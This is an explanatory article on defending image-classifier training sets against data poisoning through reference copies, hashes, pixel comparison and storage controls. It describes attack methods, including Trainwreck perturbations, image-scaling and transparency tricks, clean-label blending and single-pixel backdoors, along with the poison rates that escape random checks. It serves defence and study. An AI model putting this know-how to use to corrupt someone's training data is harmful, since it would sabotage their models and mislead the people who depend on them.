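# Defences against training-data poisoning: redundant copies, file hashes and pixel comparison, and their limits

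## How training data can be altered, and what each check compares

Data poisoning is the alteration of training data so that models trained on it fail or misbehave. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers to fit a set of examples, so anyone who can change the examples has some control over the result. The US standards institute NIST (2025) dates the first known attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms. Researchers have since poisoned spam filters, malware detectors, language models and image classifiers. An image classifier takes a picture and outputs one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "ship".

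Poisoned images are hard to find by looking, because a training set may hold millions of pictures and an attacker can change each one too slightly for a person to notice. A defender can instead compare the data with an earlier version in three simple ways: keeping trusted copies of the dataset, comparing file hashes, and comparing pixels. *Trainwreck* (Zahálka, 2023) recommends combining trusted copies with file hashes to defend against the attack of the same name, which adds faint patterns to training images so that classifiers trained on them perform badly. What each check can find depends partly on where the change was made between the original picture and the model.

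### From the source to the training array

A dataset curator finds a photograph of a cat on a public website and adds its address to a list, with the label "cat". Someone then downloads and stores the file. When training starts, software decodes the file into a grid of pixels, each normally represented by three numbers from 0 to 255 for red, green and blue. It then shrinks the grid to the size the model expects (224 by 224 pixels for VGG19, a widely used classifier) and typically rescales the numbers to lie between 0 and 1. The model trains on this final array and its label, not on the file itself.

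An attacker can act before anyone collects the picture, without breaking into any system. Joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and American, British and New Zealand agencies describes attackers who buy expired web domains that published image lists still point to, which lets them control what people later download. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) concludes that organisations must account for adversarial content in any large dataset. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adds that the volume of data makes it impractical to inspect every sample.

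An insider or an intruder can also alter the data in storage. Zahálka assumes that the attacker breaks into the victim's systems, downloads the dataset, alters it on their own machine and puts the altered version back. The attacker keeps the number of images the same, overall and in each class, because a changed count would reveal the attack.

Labels are also stored, often in a separate list or as folder names, and an attacker can corrupt them without changing any images. Zahálka tried this on CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark with 50,000 small training images in ten classes. Randomly swapping a quarter of the images between classes cut one classifier's accuracy from 88.1 to 69.3 per cent. A check that covered the image files but not their class labels would have missed this, because every image was genuine.

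An attacker can also exploit the way image files are decoded. A PNG file can carry a fourth number for each pixel, the alpha value, which sets how transparent the pixel is. Image viewers use the alpha values when they draw the picture, but much vision software discards them. *Transparency Attacks* (2024) uses this difference to build files in which a person sees one picture and the software receives another. *Exploiting Alpha Transparency In Language And Vision-Based AI Systems* (2024) reports that the trick worked on sixteen vision systems, and gives an example in which the hidden picture is a mushroom cloud. The trick is fairly limited because the two pictures must roughly match in light and dark when converted to greyscale. Still, a person who checks PNG files on a screen may not see the images the model will train on.

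The same gap opens at the resizing step, and here the evidence is better. Quiring and Rieck (2020), in *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, started from a known method for making an image that looks like one thing at full size and turns into another when software shrinks it. Write S for the innocent source image, T for the small image that the attacker wants the model to receive, and Δ for the change to S. The attacker looks for the smallest change that does the job:

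minimise ‖Δ‖² subject to: every pixel of scale(S + Δ) lies within a small tolerance of T.

This is possible because scaling algorithms do not give all pixels equal weight, as *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) explains. Quiring and Rieck shrank images from 256 pixels a side to 32, so each output pixel represented a block of 64 input pixels. Plain bilinear scaling computes an output pixel from at most four neighbouring input pixels. The other 60 or more do not affect the result, so they can still display the harmless picture.

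The attacker needs to know the scaling algorithm and the model's input size, which is plausible for an insider. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) found that only some popular preprocessing settings are vulnerable by default. It also found that antialiasing, which blends neighbouring pixels before shrinking, removed the threat in the form studied there and reduced speed by a couple of per cent. But as Quiring and Rieck point out, a defender who prevents the attack this way does not learn that somebody has tampered with the dataset.

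Comparing a file with a clean original exposes the alpha and scaling tricks, because both require the attacker to change the file, even if the picture looks normal on a screen. An attack that alters only the decoding or resizing code is harder to detect, because every stored file would still match its original while the training array would not. NIST lists control of source code among the capabilities a poisoner may have. Legitimate resizing causes a milder problem, because the resized file no longer matches its original. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises storing each permanently resized, cropped or flipped image as a new entry with a record of the change, which provides a reference for checking the new version.

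### What the attacker wants

NIST sorts poisoning by its effect on the trained model. An availability attack lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs in general, until the model is of little use. In an early example, researchers trained a spam filter on spam containing many words from legitimate mail, and the filter began to block legitimate mail. A targeted attack changes the model's answers only for a few inputs the attacker has chosen. A backdoor is behaviour planted in training that appears only when an input contains the attacker's trigger, such as a small patch in one corner of an image. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) instead divides attacks into indiscriminate and targeted ones, and counts backdoors as targeted.

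The attacker's aim determines what else might reveal an attack. Availability attacks usually show up in routine accuracy measurements, according to NIST. But Zahálka argues, in effect, that an attacker can settle for moderate damage, which the victim may blame on a poor choice of model or low-quality data. Targeted attacks and backdoors barely change measured accuracy. When Quiring and Rieck put a black square in the corner of 5 per cent of the training images and changed their labels to a class they chose, the classifier assigned nearly every image with the square to that class, and its accuracy on unmodified images hardly changed.

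The simplest way to poison a classifier is to give images false labels, but a person who reviews the labels may notice. In clean-label poisoning the attacker changes the image and its label stays correct. NIST regards this as a realistic assumption wherever somebody other than the attacker assigns the labels, as when people submit files to a malware-scanning service and antivirus software labels them. One method makes a classifier mistake a particular dog for a cat. The attacker takes ordinary cat pictures X and blends a faint copy of the dog picture Z into each:

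X′ = αZ + (1 − α)X

With α at 0.3, each altered picture is 30 per cent dog and 70 per cent cat, and it keeps the label "cat", which a reviewer would accept. After training on enough of these, the model classifies the unaltered dog picture as a cat. Although the label is clean, a careful viewer can still make out the dog at full size, so Quiring and Rieck hid the blend with a scaling attack. Clean-label backdoors also tend to need more altered images than backdoors with false labels.

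### Perturbations and the limit ε

In most of the attacks that matter for pixel comparison, the attacker adds a pattern of small changes, called a perturbation δ, to an image x to produce the altered image x′ = x + δ. To keep the pattern invisible, the attacker changes no pixel value by more than a perturbation limit ε. A common limit is 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, about 3 per cent of the range, which papers that rescale pixels to between 0 and 1 write as 8/255. The scaling attack has no such limit on the full-size image and can change a few pixels by a large amount.

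*What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (2023) distinguishes class-wise perturbations, where every altered image of a class receives the same δ, from sample-wise ones, where each image receives its own. A universal perturbation is one δ added to many different images, so a class-wise perturbation is a universal one confined to a class. Three made-up greyscale images, each only three pixels long, are enough to show the difference with ε = 8:

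| Image | Original pixels | One δ for the whole dataset | Class-wise δ | Sample-wise δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat 1 | 120, 64, 200 | +8, −8, +3 | +8, −8, +3 | +8, −8, +3 |
| Cat 2 | 30, 90, 151 | +8, −8, +3 | +8, −8, +3 | −2, +7, +8 |
| Dog | 77, 210, 14 | +8, −8, +3 | −5, +8, −8 | −5, +8, −8 |

Under the class-wise scheme, the first cat becomes 128, 56, 203 and the second becomes 38, 82, 154. The altered cats have nothing obvious in common, but subtracting the originals leaves the same residual, +8, −8, +3, for both. The residuals don't always match exactly. A pixel that starts at 252 can rise only to 255, so its residual is 3 instead of the pattern's 8. The reason to keep the originals is that the subtraction requires them.

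People also use such perturbations for protection. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) describes "unlearnable examples", pictures that their owner has perturbed so that anyone who trains on them without permission gets a poor model. The perturbation gives the model a shortcut, so it learns to recognise the added pattern instead of the picture's content. An attacker can use the same technique to ruin somebody else's model.

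The poison rate is the share of training items that the attacker alters. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) reports its effect on CIFAR-10 for six existing methods of making unlearnable examples. Accuracy on clean test images was between 91.5 and 92.7 per cent when 10 per cent of the training images were perturbed, and still between 70.4 and 82.5 per cent when 90 per cent were. A model can apparently learn a lot from a small share of clean images, so an availability attack of this kind has to alter nearly all of them, and comparing a few with the originals would expose it. A backdoor in 5 per cent of the images is harder to catch this way, because ten images drawn at random would all be clean about 60 per cent of the time. Some backdoors also make very small changes. Zhao and colleagues cite one that changes a single pixel in each image and another that alters only the least significant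 bits of pixel values. To find those, a defender has to check every image and cannot ignore small differences.

### What each check compares

A redundant copy lets a defender compare the dataset in use with a full copy stored where the attacker may not have reached. A hash check compares a file's current hash, a short fingerprint of its bytes, with one recorded earlier. A pixel comparison decodes both versions of an image and subtracts one set of pixel values from the other, so it finds no difference when someone has re-saved the file with different compression but identical pixels. A duplicate search compares the images within one dataset with each other, either exactly or by perceptual hash, a fingerprint of how an image looks.

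"Redundancy" has two meanings in work on datasets. Zahálka uses it to mean separate copies of an entire dataset in several locations, each with its own access controls. People who clean datasets use it to mean repeated or nearly repeated images within one dataset, which they generally want to remove. Separate copies give a defender something to compare against, while repeated images do so only if an attacker happens to alter one instance of a picture and miss another. Copies made from an already poisoned dataset are poisoned too. From here on, a redundant copy is always a copy of the whole dataset, and the reference copy is the stored version that the defender treats as correct.

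The Australian Cyber Security Centre asks organisations that use other people's data to make sure that nobody has compromised it when it comes in, and that nobody can compromise it afterwards. Hashes and pixel comparisons help with the second task. They can reveal a change made after the defender set the reference, whether an insider, an intruder or a failing disk caused it. They provide no evidence about whether the data was already compromised when it came in, as it was in the real incidents that NIST lists. In 2016 Twitter users fed Microsoft's chatbot Tay material that led the company to withdraw the chatbot within a day. Spammers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's filter, and someone submitted variants of a ransomware family to the scanning service VirusTotal so that it would misclassify them. In each case the poison came in as new data, so there was no earlier clean version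 to compare it with.

The three-pixel cat is a small example of this. If the defender stores the values 120, 64, 200 and an attacker later changes the picture to 128, 56, 203, the hash no longer matches and subtracting the stored values from the current ones gives +8, −8, +3. If the attacker made the change before the defender stored the picture, the stored values are also 128, 56, 203, so the hash matches and the subtraction gives 0, 0, 0.

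## Universal perturbations in training data

Universal perturbations began as an attack on trained classifiers. Researchers already knew how to compute a separate pattern for each picture that would make a classifier change its answer. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) found that a single faint pattern could do this for most pictures, including ones not used to compute it.

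Write k(x) for the label that a classifier gives image x. A universal perturbation δ meets two conditions:

1. no value in δ is larger than ε in either direction;
2. k(x + δ) ≠ k(x) for at least some chosen share of images x.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues find a universal perturbation δ by starting with δ = 0 and going through a set of sample images. Whenever the classifier gives x + δ the same label as the original image x, they compute the smallest extra change that would push the image into another class, add it to δ, and cut back any values that exceed the limit ε. They repeat this until δ changes the labels of enough images.

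The researchers computed their patterns from 10,000 ImageNet photographs, using ε = 10 on the scale from 0 to 255, and tested them on 50,000 others. The share of labels that changed ranged from 77.8 per cent for the network VGG-19 to 93.7 per cent for VGG-F. A pattern computed from only 500 photographs, fewer than one for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, still changed over 30 per cent of the labels from GoogLeNet. Patterns also worked on other networks, and the one computed for VGG-19 changed more than half of the labels on each of five others. Each network has many such patterns. Five computed for GoogLeNet overlapped very little, so a defender could not rely on searching for known ones.

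In 2016, further training on perturbed photographs helped VGG-F only a little. After five more passes through the data, a new pattern still changed 76.2 per cent of its labels. Later repairs work much better. Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, adjusted seven finished networks using at most 5 per cent of the clean training images. The share of images that an attacker could push into a chosen class fell from 79 to 3 per cent on average, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by about two points. Such repairs protect a finished model against altered inputs, but do not address a model that learned from altered training images.

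### What changes when the pattern is in the training set

At test time, a universal perturbation pushes images across class boundaries that the classifier has already learned. During training the classifier is still forming those boundaries, so it can learn the perturbation as a shortcut, as it does with unlearnable examples. This depends on how the pattern relates to the labels. A pattern on every image does not help the classifier tell cats from ships, whereas one on all the cats and nothing else identifies cats almost perfectly in training but is missing from the test images.

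In *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) compared giving each CIFAR-10 image its own noise with giving all images of a class the same pattern, at ε = 8. They tested both random noise and noise computed to increase a trained classifier's error. Both kinds stopped the network from learning when the images of a class shared a pattern, but neither did when each image had its own. They made the error-increasing patterns by applying the 2016 universal procedure to one class at a time. Most of the damage came after about the fifteenth epoch (an epoch is one pass through the training set), so stopping early could save part of the accuracy, but the best result with the error-increasing patterns was still only about 50 per cent.

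The shared change can be much smaller than a full pattern. In *Are You Tampering With My Data?*, Alberti, Pondenkandath and colleagues (2018) set the blue value of one pixel to zero, at the same position in every training image of one class. This changed only one of the 3,072 numbers in each CIFAR-10 image. To trigger this backdoor, they made the same change to test images of a second class, and four of their six networks misclassified between 74.1 and 98.9 per cent of them. Accuracy looked normal during training, partly because the researchers had also altered the images used to monitor training.

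The single-pixel change is difficult for pixel comparison to handle. Setting the pixel's blue value to 0 lowers a value of 200 by 200 and a value of 30 by 30. Both changes far exceed the usual limit of 8, and the residual differs from image to image. The altered images share the position of the changed pixel and its final value. A comparison that averaged differences over the whole picture could easily miss the change.

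### How Trainwreck alters a dataset

Zahálka designed the Trainwreck attack for economic sabotage. He estimates the cost to the victim as the loss of accuracy multiplied by the time it lasts, so an attacker does more damage if the cause is hard to find. The attacker replaces the stored training images but leaves the test images unchanged, so the victim measures a real fall in accuracy.

The attacker uses features from a publicly available vision model to estimate which classes look most alike, and trains a stand-in classifier (the surrogate) on the stolen data. For each class, the attacker then computes a single pattern that pushes the surrogate's predictions towards the most similar other class, much as in the 2016 procedure. The pattern changes each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255. The attacker adds it to a randomly chosen share π of the images in each class, without changing the labels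 or image counts.

Zahálka uses one pattern per class because the attacker does not know what kind of model the victim will train. A pattern computed for a single image tends to depend on peculiarities of the surrogate model, while one computed from thousands of images is more likely to affect other models too.

For CIFAR-10 at π = 1, a defender would find 50,000 altered images but only ten patterns. At π = 0.25, there would be 12,500 altered images, 1,250 in each class. If the defender compared ten randomly chosen images with their clean originals, at least one would differ about 94 per cent of the time. Zahálka's proposed defences all require clean originals.

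### What the 2023 experiments found

Zahálka attacked CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar benchmark with 100 classes, and trained three kinds of classifier on each for 30 epochs. Zahálka trained EfficientNetV2 and ResNeXt-101 from scratch. The third, ViT-L-16, was a vision transformer with roughly 300 million parameters, already pretrained on ImageNet, and Zahálka trained only a new final layer for it. The surrogate was ResNet-50, an older network that was less accurate than any of the three.

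He compared Trainwreck with three simpler attacks. RandomSwap swaps randomly chosen images between classes. JSDSwap swaps images between similar classes, using the same similarity estimates as Trainwreck. AdvReplace gives each image its own perturbation and ignores which classes are similar. The table gives accuracy on clean test images, in per cent.

| Training data | EfficientNetV2, CIFAR-10 | ResNeXt, CIFAR-10 | Frozen ViT, CIFAR-10 | EfficientNetV2, CIFAR-100 | ResNeXt, CIFAR-100 | Frozen ViT, CIFAR-100 |
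|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 89.62 | 88.08 | 97.95 | 68.76 | 63.09 | 85.63 |
| RandomSwap, π = 0.25 | 81.15 | 69.33 | 96.38 | 52.72 | 43.27 | 73.66 |
| JSDSwap, π = 0.25 | 80.71 | 70.05 | 89.65 | 54.47 | 48.16 | 65.85 |
| AdvReplace, π = 1 | 86.20 | 83.69 | 96.48 | 64.35 | 58.60 | 79.30 |
| Trainwreck, π = 1 | 11.46 | 12.11 | 96.00 | 1.57 | 1.35 | 77.88 |

Random guessing would score 10 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 1 per cent on CIFAR-100, so Trainwreck left the two networks trained from scratch almost useless. The frozen transformer lost about two points on CIFAR-10 and eight on CIFAR-100. Zahálka attributes these smaller losses to the perturbations being too weak to have much effect on a mostly frozen model. The experiment included no transformer trained from scratch, so it cannot separate the effect of the transformer design from those of pretraining and freezing.

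Accuracy fell little when the poison rate π was below 0.5, moderately between 0.5 and 0.8, and steeply above 0.8. An attacker who wanted a modest, puzzling loss of accuracy would still have to alter at least half of the files.

Swapping does more damage per altered image. JSDSwap hurt the frozen transformer more by altering a quarter of the images than Trainwreck did by altering all of them. However, swaps are much easier to notice, because a ship in a folder of dogs stands out to anyone scrolling through it. Zahálka treated π = 0.25 as the highest rate an attacker could use without being noticed and did not test higher rates.

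Perturbations can do serious harm even when the images in a class do not share them. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) report in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* that an attack with a separate perturbation for each image cut a ResNet-18 network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 6.25 per cent. That attack was stronger than AdvReplace, using 250 steps of computation per image where Zahálka used ten, so AdvReplace may have done poorly because it was too weak. A defender should therefore not assume that the altered images of a class will share a residual.

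### The same technique as protection

Most research on such perturbations is about unlearnable examples, which protect pictures against scraping, the mass collection of pictures from the web. The survey *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026) treats the perturbations as this kind of protection. Other researchers call the same methods availability attacks or delusive attacks, among other names.

Huang and colleagues introduced the term "unlearnable examples" together with a new kind of noise. Trainwreck pushes an image towards a wrong class. Their noise does the opposite and makes the correct label as easy as possible to predict. If θ stands for the surrogate's internal numbers and L for its error on an image x with label y, the method looks for

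min over θ of the average over all images of [ min over δ of L(x + δ, y) ], with no value of δ larger than ε.

Once the error is close to zero, training has almost nothing left to correct, so the classifier learns little about the picture itself. Using one noise pattern per class, Huang and colleagues reduced ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.95 to 16.42 per cent on CIFAR-10, and from 76.52 to 2.70 per cent on 100 classes of ImageNet. Separate noise for each image worked nearly as well on CIFAR-10, reducing accuracy to 19.93 per cent.

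An attacker needs little data or computing power to make these perturbations. Huang and colleagues computed class patterns from a fifth of the training set, and patterns computed on ImageNet also worked on CIFAR-10. Yu and colleagues later generated random patterns, separable by class with a simple linear rule, without using a surrogate model. This took under three seconds on an ordinary processor, compared with about an hour on the same machine to compute the earlier kinds of noise for CIFAR-10. The random patterns cut ResNet-18's accuracy to 13.54 per cent.

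Yu and colleagues also explain why people who protect pictures may prefer separate noise for each one. If all the pictures in a class share a pattern and one original leaks, anyone can work out the pattern and subtract it from the rest. A defender who still had a few clean originals could do the same.

A curator cannot tell from the pixel changes whether somebody made them to protect photographs or to ruin a model, but the timing usually differs. The intruder in Trainwreck changes files that the victim already holds, while a photographer perturbs a picture before any curator downloads it, so the curator never has a clean version.

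### Attacks on part of the data

Even a small share of clean images undoes most of the damage, and in one experiment the perturbed images slightly improved accuracy. Huang and colleagues added their class-wise noise to 80 per cent of CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-18 trained on the whole set reached 87.23 per cent accuracy. When they trained it on only the clean 20 per cent, it reached 84.30 per cent.

This suits someone protecting photographs, because the photographs contribute almost nothing to the model. It is of little use to a saboteur, who wants the poisoned data to make the model worse. Some newer work still aims to protect images. In tests on partly perturbed data, *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) treats accuracy close to that from the clean images alone as success. *When Priors Backfire* (2026) reports accuracy slightly below that of clean training when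 10 to 30 per cent of the images carry its perturbations. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* notes that researchers have not agreed on how to judge unlearnability, so some papers may count low accuracy as success while others count little gain.

*Beyond Full Poisoning* (Yu and Sakuma, 2025) presents an attack designed to do real harm when only part of the training data is poisoned. The attacker first trains a deliberately bad model, giving random wrong labels to the images they control. They then restore the correct labels and adjust the perturbations on those images so that a model trained on them ends up with nearly the same parameters as the bad one. Both training runs include clean images, so the method accounts for their influence. The table gives ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent, for different poison rates and perturbation limits. With clean data only, accuracy was 94.2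 per cent.

| Limit ε | π = 0.2 | π = 0.4 | π = 0.6 | π = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 93.5 | 92.3 | 91.3 | 90.9 |
| 16 | 92.7 | 91.1 | 83.9 | 78.0 |
| 25 | 88.4 | 72.0 | 64.1 | 60.2 |

With ε limited to 8, as in Trainwreck, the attack barely worked. The large drops in accuracy required ε = 25, which is nearly a tenth of the full pixel range and presumably easier to see. Seven earlier methods, most of them also limited to ε = 25, left accuracy between 86.4 and 93.8 per cent when four-fifths of the images were perturbed, so the new method is a real advance over them.

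These figures assume that the attacker does not know which clean images the victim will use and has to practise on similar ones. When the attacker knew the images, as an intruder who had copied the whole dataset would, accuracy at π = 0.8 fell to 57.8 per cent, below the 84.30 per cent that Huang and colleagues got from a clean fifth of CIFAR-10. The two experiments used different training settings, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the perturbed images lowered accuracy. Even so, the attack needs a poison rate of about 0.4, and at that rate a random check of ten images against clean originals would find an altered one more than 99 per cent of the time.

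Poisoning a single class is harder to catch. Yu and colleagues perturbed every image in one class of CIFAR-10 and left the other nine alone. Accuracy fell to 2.7 per cent on the poisoned class but stayed at 94.7 per cent on the rest. Average accuracy over all ten classes therefore fell by only about nine points, and the victim would have to measure each class separately to find the cause. A random sample of ten training images would contain no poisoned ones about 35 per cent of the time.

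A random check is much less likely to find the poison when the perturbed classes are a small share of a dataset with many classes. Huang and colleagues perturbed the pictures of 50 of the 10,575 people in a face dataset. The trained system recognised clean photographs of those 50 only 16 per cent of the time, against 86 per cent for everyone else. If each person had a similar number of pictures, a random check of ten pictures would miss the poison about 95 per cent of the time. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) reports the same effect, with accuracy near zero on the perturbed classes and little change elsewhere. A defender who is worried about a particular class or person should therefore compare all the images of that class or person with the originals.

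### What the choice of training method can recover

The damage depends partly on how the victim trains. Standard data augmentation, which randomly alters or blends images during training, brought accuracy on Huang and colleagues' fully perturbed CIFAR-10 back to 58.51 per cent at best. Adversarial training, which adds new worst-case perturbations to the images at every step so that the model stops relying on faint patterns, brought it to 79 per cent. That is still well below the 95 per cent that clean data gives, and a victim who doesn't suspect poisoning has little reason to accept the loss.

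Newer attacks resist these methods to varying degrees. When Yu and Sakuma's attack perturbed all of CIFAR-10 at ε = 25, adversarial training raised accuracy only from 19.4 to 44.9 per cent. Work on countermeasures continues, for instance in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets* (2026). Pretraining also seems to help the victim. *When Priors Backfire* examines the vulnerability of unlearnable examples to pretraining, and the frozen transformer survived Trainwreck well. Zahálka reports no tests of Trainwreck against adversarial training, so his 2023 figures for networks trained from scratch apply to a victim who took no precautions.

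One countermeasure detected Yu and Sakuma's attack every time. The victim trains a separate model on the data from each source and looks for one that does unusually badly on clean test images. A model trained only on poisoned data does very badly, even when mixing in clean data would have hidden some of the damage. This works if the poison came from one supplier among several. If an intruder scatters altered files through a single stored dataset, there is no clean source to compare with a poisoned one, and the victim would have to compare the files themselves with earlier copies.

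## Keeping a reference copy the attacker cannot also change

Comparing files with earlier copies only helps if the attacker has not changed those copies too. For this reason, Zahálka puts data redundancy first among his defences. If an attacker poisons the only copy, the victim has no clean version to compare it with or restore.

Zahálka argues for redundancy in a few sentences and reports no experiment on it. He also does not discuss how the attacker gets into the victim's systems, which affects which copies the attacker can change. Someone who has stolen a researcher's password may reach only the working dataset, while someone with an administrator's account may reach every copy. The defender has to store the copies so that no single break-in reaches all of them.

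### When to make the copy

The earlier a defender makes the reference copy, the less time anyone has had to tamper with the data. *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the NSA, CISA, FBI and partner agencies, advises organisations to examine a dataset before taking it in, store nothing that looks suspicious, and digitally sign the dataset at that point. From then on, the organisation has to protect the dataset against its own staff as well as outsiders.

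A dataset is rarely ready for training when it arrives, though. People delete broken files, correct labels and resize pictures, so the prepared dataset no longer matches a copy made on arrival. A copy made after this work will match, but it will also include any tampering from the weeks in between.

The defender can avoid the dilemma by storing two reference copies, one of the raw data on arrival and one of the prepared dataset when it is finished. If a program did the preparation, running it again on the raw copy should reproduce the prepared one, and any difference needs an explanation. Rerunning the program won't reproduce corrections that people made by hand, so the defender also needs a record of who changed which label and when.

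Datasets also grow, so each time the defender accepts new images, they should save a new version of the reference and keep the old one. Overwriting it would discard the only evidence of what the dataset looked like before the update.

### What the copy must include

To catch label swaps like Zahálka's, the reference copy has to record which label belongs to which file, as well as the images themselves. The NSA, CISA, FBI and partner agencies recommend checking before training that the descriptive information stored with a dataset is complete and consistent. This helps catch missing or garbled labels, but a dataset with swapped labels would pass because every image would still have a valid label. Only a comparison with the earlier labels would expose the swap.

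The copy should also record the splits, meaning which images the team uses for training, for monitoring progress and for the final test. The agencies ask for no overlap between these sets so that measurements are sound. Preventing overlap also helps security, because an attacker who slipped test images into the training set could raise the measured accuracy and hide damage done elsewhere. An attacker can also alter the monitoring images, as Alberti and colleagues did, and a defender who protected only the training images would have no clean monitoring images to restore.

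The reference copy should include the preprocessing code, because that code determines what the model receives. Someone who switched the resizing step from an antialiased method to plain bilinear scaling would make scaling attacks possible again without changing any images. The copy also needs the code's settings and the version numbers of the image libraries, since a library update can change the default scaling method. Many training programs also flip or crop images at random as they load them and never save the results, so the code is the only record of those changes.

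### Where to keep the copies and who can change them

Zahálka does not say how many copies to keep. Comparing two copies reveals that something has changed, but not which copy is clean. A third may identify the clean one, at a storage cost that depends on the size of the data. CIFAR-10's training images take up about 154 megabytes uncompressed, so storing a third copy costs almost nothing. A million photographs of 100 kilobytes each take up 100 gigabytes, which is still cheap to store compared with collecting and labelling them again. For collections of billions of images, a defender may have to keep fewer full copies and rely more on hashes.

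How the copies are updated matters more than how many there are. Many organisations synchronise their storage automatically, so a change to one copy soon appears in the others. This protects against a failed disk or a fire but not against tampering, because the software copies poisoned images too. An hour after an attack, all three copies may be identical, and comparing them would find nothing. At least one copy must therefore stay outside the synchronisation and change only when a person decides to update it.

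Shared access is the other common weakness. If one administrator account controls copies in two data centres, an attacker who steals its password can change both, even if the data centres are on different continents. Backup software that holds a login for every storage system it writes to creates the same risk. The training program only needs to read the data, so its account should have no permission to change or delete anything. People who edit the working dataset should not be able to edit the reference copy, and somebody outside the training team can hold the account that can. For large or sensitive datasets, an organisation can require two people to approve each update. Keeping the disk disconnected except during updates makes it harder to reach over a network, although an insider could steal it.

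Such permissions protect data only if the credentials behind them are secure. Dataconomy (2024) reported that Hugging Face, a company whose site hosts shared models and datasets, had detected unauthorised access to Spaces, its platform for publishing AI applications. The company suspected that intruders had obtained some "secrets", the stored credentials that applications use to log in to other services. It revoked the compromised tokens and advised users to switch to fine-grained ones, which restrict what each token can do. A thief who steals a token that can only read one dataset can see the data but not poison it, while a token with write access to every dataset in an account would let the thief replace any of them.

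Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July after another intrusion, reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets but no evidence of tampering with public ones. At the time, the company was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected partner or customer data.

A team that trains on a public dataset might count the host's version as one of its own copies. This has some value, because the host has different staff and passwords. But if the team's software fetches the latest version before each training run, a change at the host reaches the team's copy within a day. The team should download a specific version once, store it as a reference, and investigate any later difference.

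### Write-once and versioned storage

Ordinary storage lets anyone with the right permission overwrite a file, and the old contents disappear. Write-once storage prevents a saved file from being changed or deleted, usually until a set date. Versioned storage allows changes but keeps the old contents as an earlier version.

Write-once storage protects a reference copy better than versioned storage does, provided nobody can lift the lock. Some products let an administrator lift it, and the lock is then only as secure as that administrator's account. Versioned storage is more convenient for a dataset that people are still correcting, but an intruder with permission to delete old versions, or to shorten how long the system keeps them, can poison the files and then remove the clean versions.

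Versioning can also help reveal attacks that alter most of a dataset, because the store keeps both the old and new versions of every changed file. A Trainwreck attack at a poison rate of 1 would roughly double the store's size, which an administrator who watches storage use might notice. A backdoor in 5 per cent of the images would add only about 5 per cent, which is easy to mistake for routine changes.

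The NSA, CISA, FBI and partner agencies recommend using an append-only database where feasible, which accepts new entries but never alters existing ones. They want whoever makes a revision to sign it, so that readers can trace each change to a person. Such a database preserves the clean images but does not by itself keep poisoned images out of training. An intruder can add a poisoned image as the newest version of a file, and a training program that always loads the newest version will use it. The program should instead load an approved, fixed version.

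The agencies also advise checking the database's certificate each time someone opens the database for a training run. If the check fails, the team should stop the run and audit the whole database. This rule lets an intruder halt training by changing a single file, but that harms the defender less than training on poisoned data.

### How long to keep old copies

Backups take up space, so organisations delete old ones on a schedule. Suppose the backup software makes a full copy every night and deletes each copy after 30 days. If an intruder poisons the dataset on day 0, the last clean backup is from the night before, and the software deletes it around day 30. If the team discovers the tampering on day 45, its oldest backup is from day 15, and all 30 backups contain the poison.

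A defender therefore needs to keep old copies for longer than an attack could go unnoticed, but that period is hard to estimate. The NSA, CISA, FBI and partner agencies suggest that gradual changes in a system's performance are more likely to come from data drift, the ordinary change in a model's inputs over time, while abrupt changes are more likely to come from an attacker. This is reasonable as a first guess, but an attacker who knows it can raise the share of poisoned data a little before each retraining, and the decline in performance may be mistaken for drift for months.

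Regular comparison with the reference copy limits how long tampering can go unnoticed. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which the British government commissioned for its voluntary code, defines "regularly" as anything from continuous or daily action for high risks to quarterly or annual action for lower ones. If backups are kept for 30 days, a weekly check leaves about three weeks to react. With a quarterly check, the last clean backup could have been deleted two months before anyone looks. Checking less often can also increase the damage. By Zahálka's measure of cost, a ten-point loss of accuracy that lasts 90 days costs nearly thirteen times as much as one that lasts a week.

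The safest way to solve the retention problem is to exempt the reference copy from scheduled deletion. The defender keeps one copy of each dataset version used to train a model, permanently or at least for as long as anyone uses the model, and lets the nightly backups expire as usual.

Permanent copies can conflict with duties to delete data, for instance when a person in a photograph withdraws consent. Sotiropoulos gives automated purging as one way to comply with a retention policy, and according to the joint guidance, even an append-only database may need to have material removed when it is no longer relevant. A purge program is a risk because it has permission to delete from every copy. The defender can limit this risk by having a person approve each deletion and by recording which images were deleted and why, so that anyone who later compares the copies does not mistake a lawful deletion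 for an attack. A write-once lock with no end date may also prevent the organisation from deleting a picture it is required to delete.

### Voting between copies

When copies disagree and none has a better claim than the others, the defender can take a vote. With three copies, the defender accepts the version of each file that at least two of them share. Suppose that each copy has a probability p of alteration during some period, and that an attack on one copy makes an attack on the others neither more nor less likely. Then

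P(at least two copies altered) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³.

The term 3p²(1 − p) is the chance that exactly two copies are altered, which can happen in three ways, and p³ is the chance that all three are. If p is 0.05, a figure chosen for illustration, the sum is 0.007125 + 0.000125 = 0.00725, or about 1 in 138. With a single copy, the risk would be 1 in 20.

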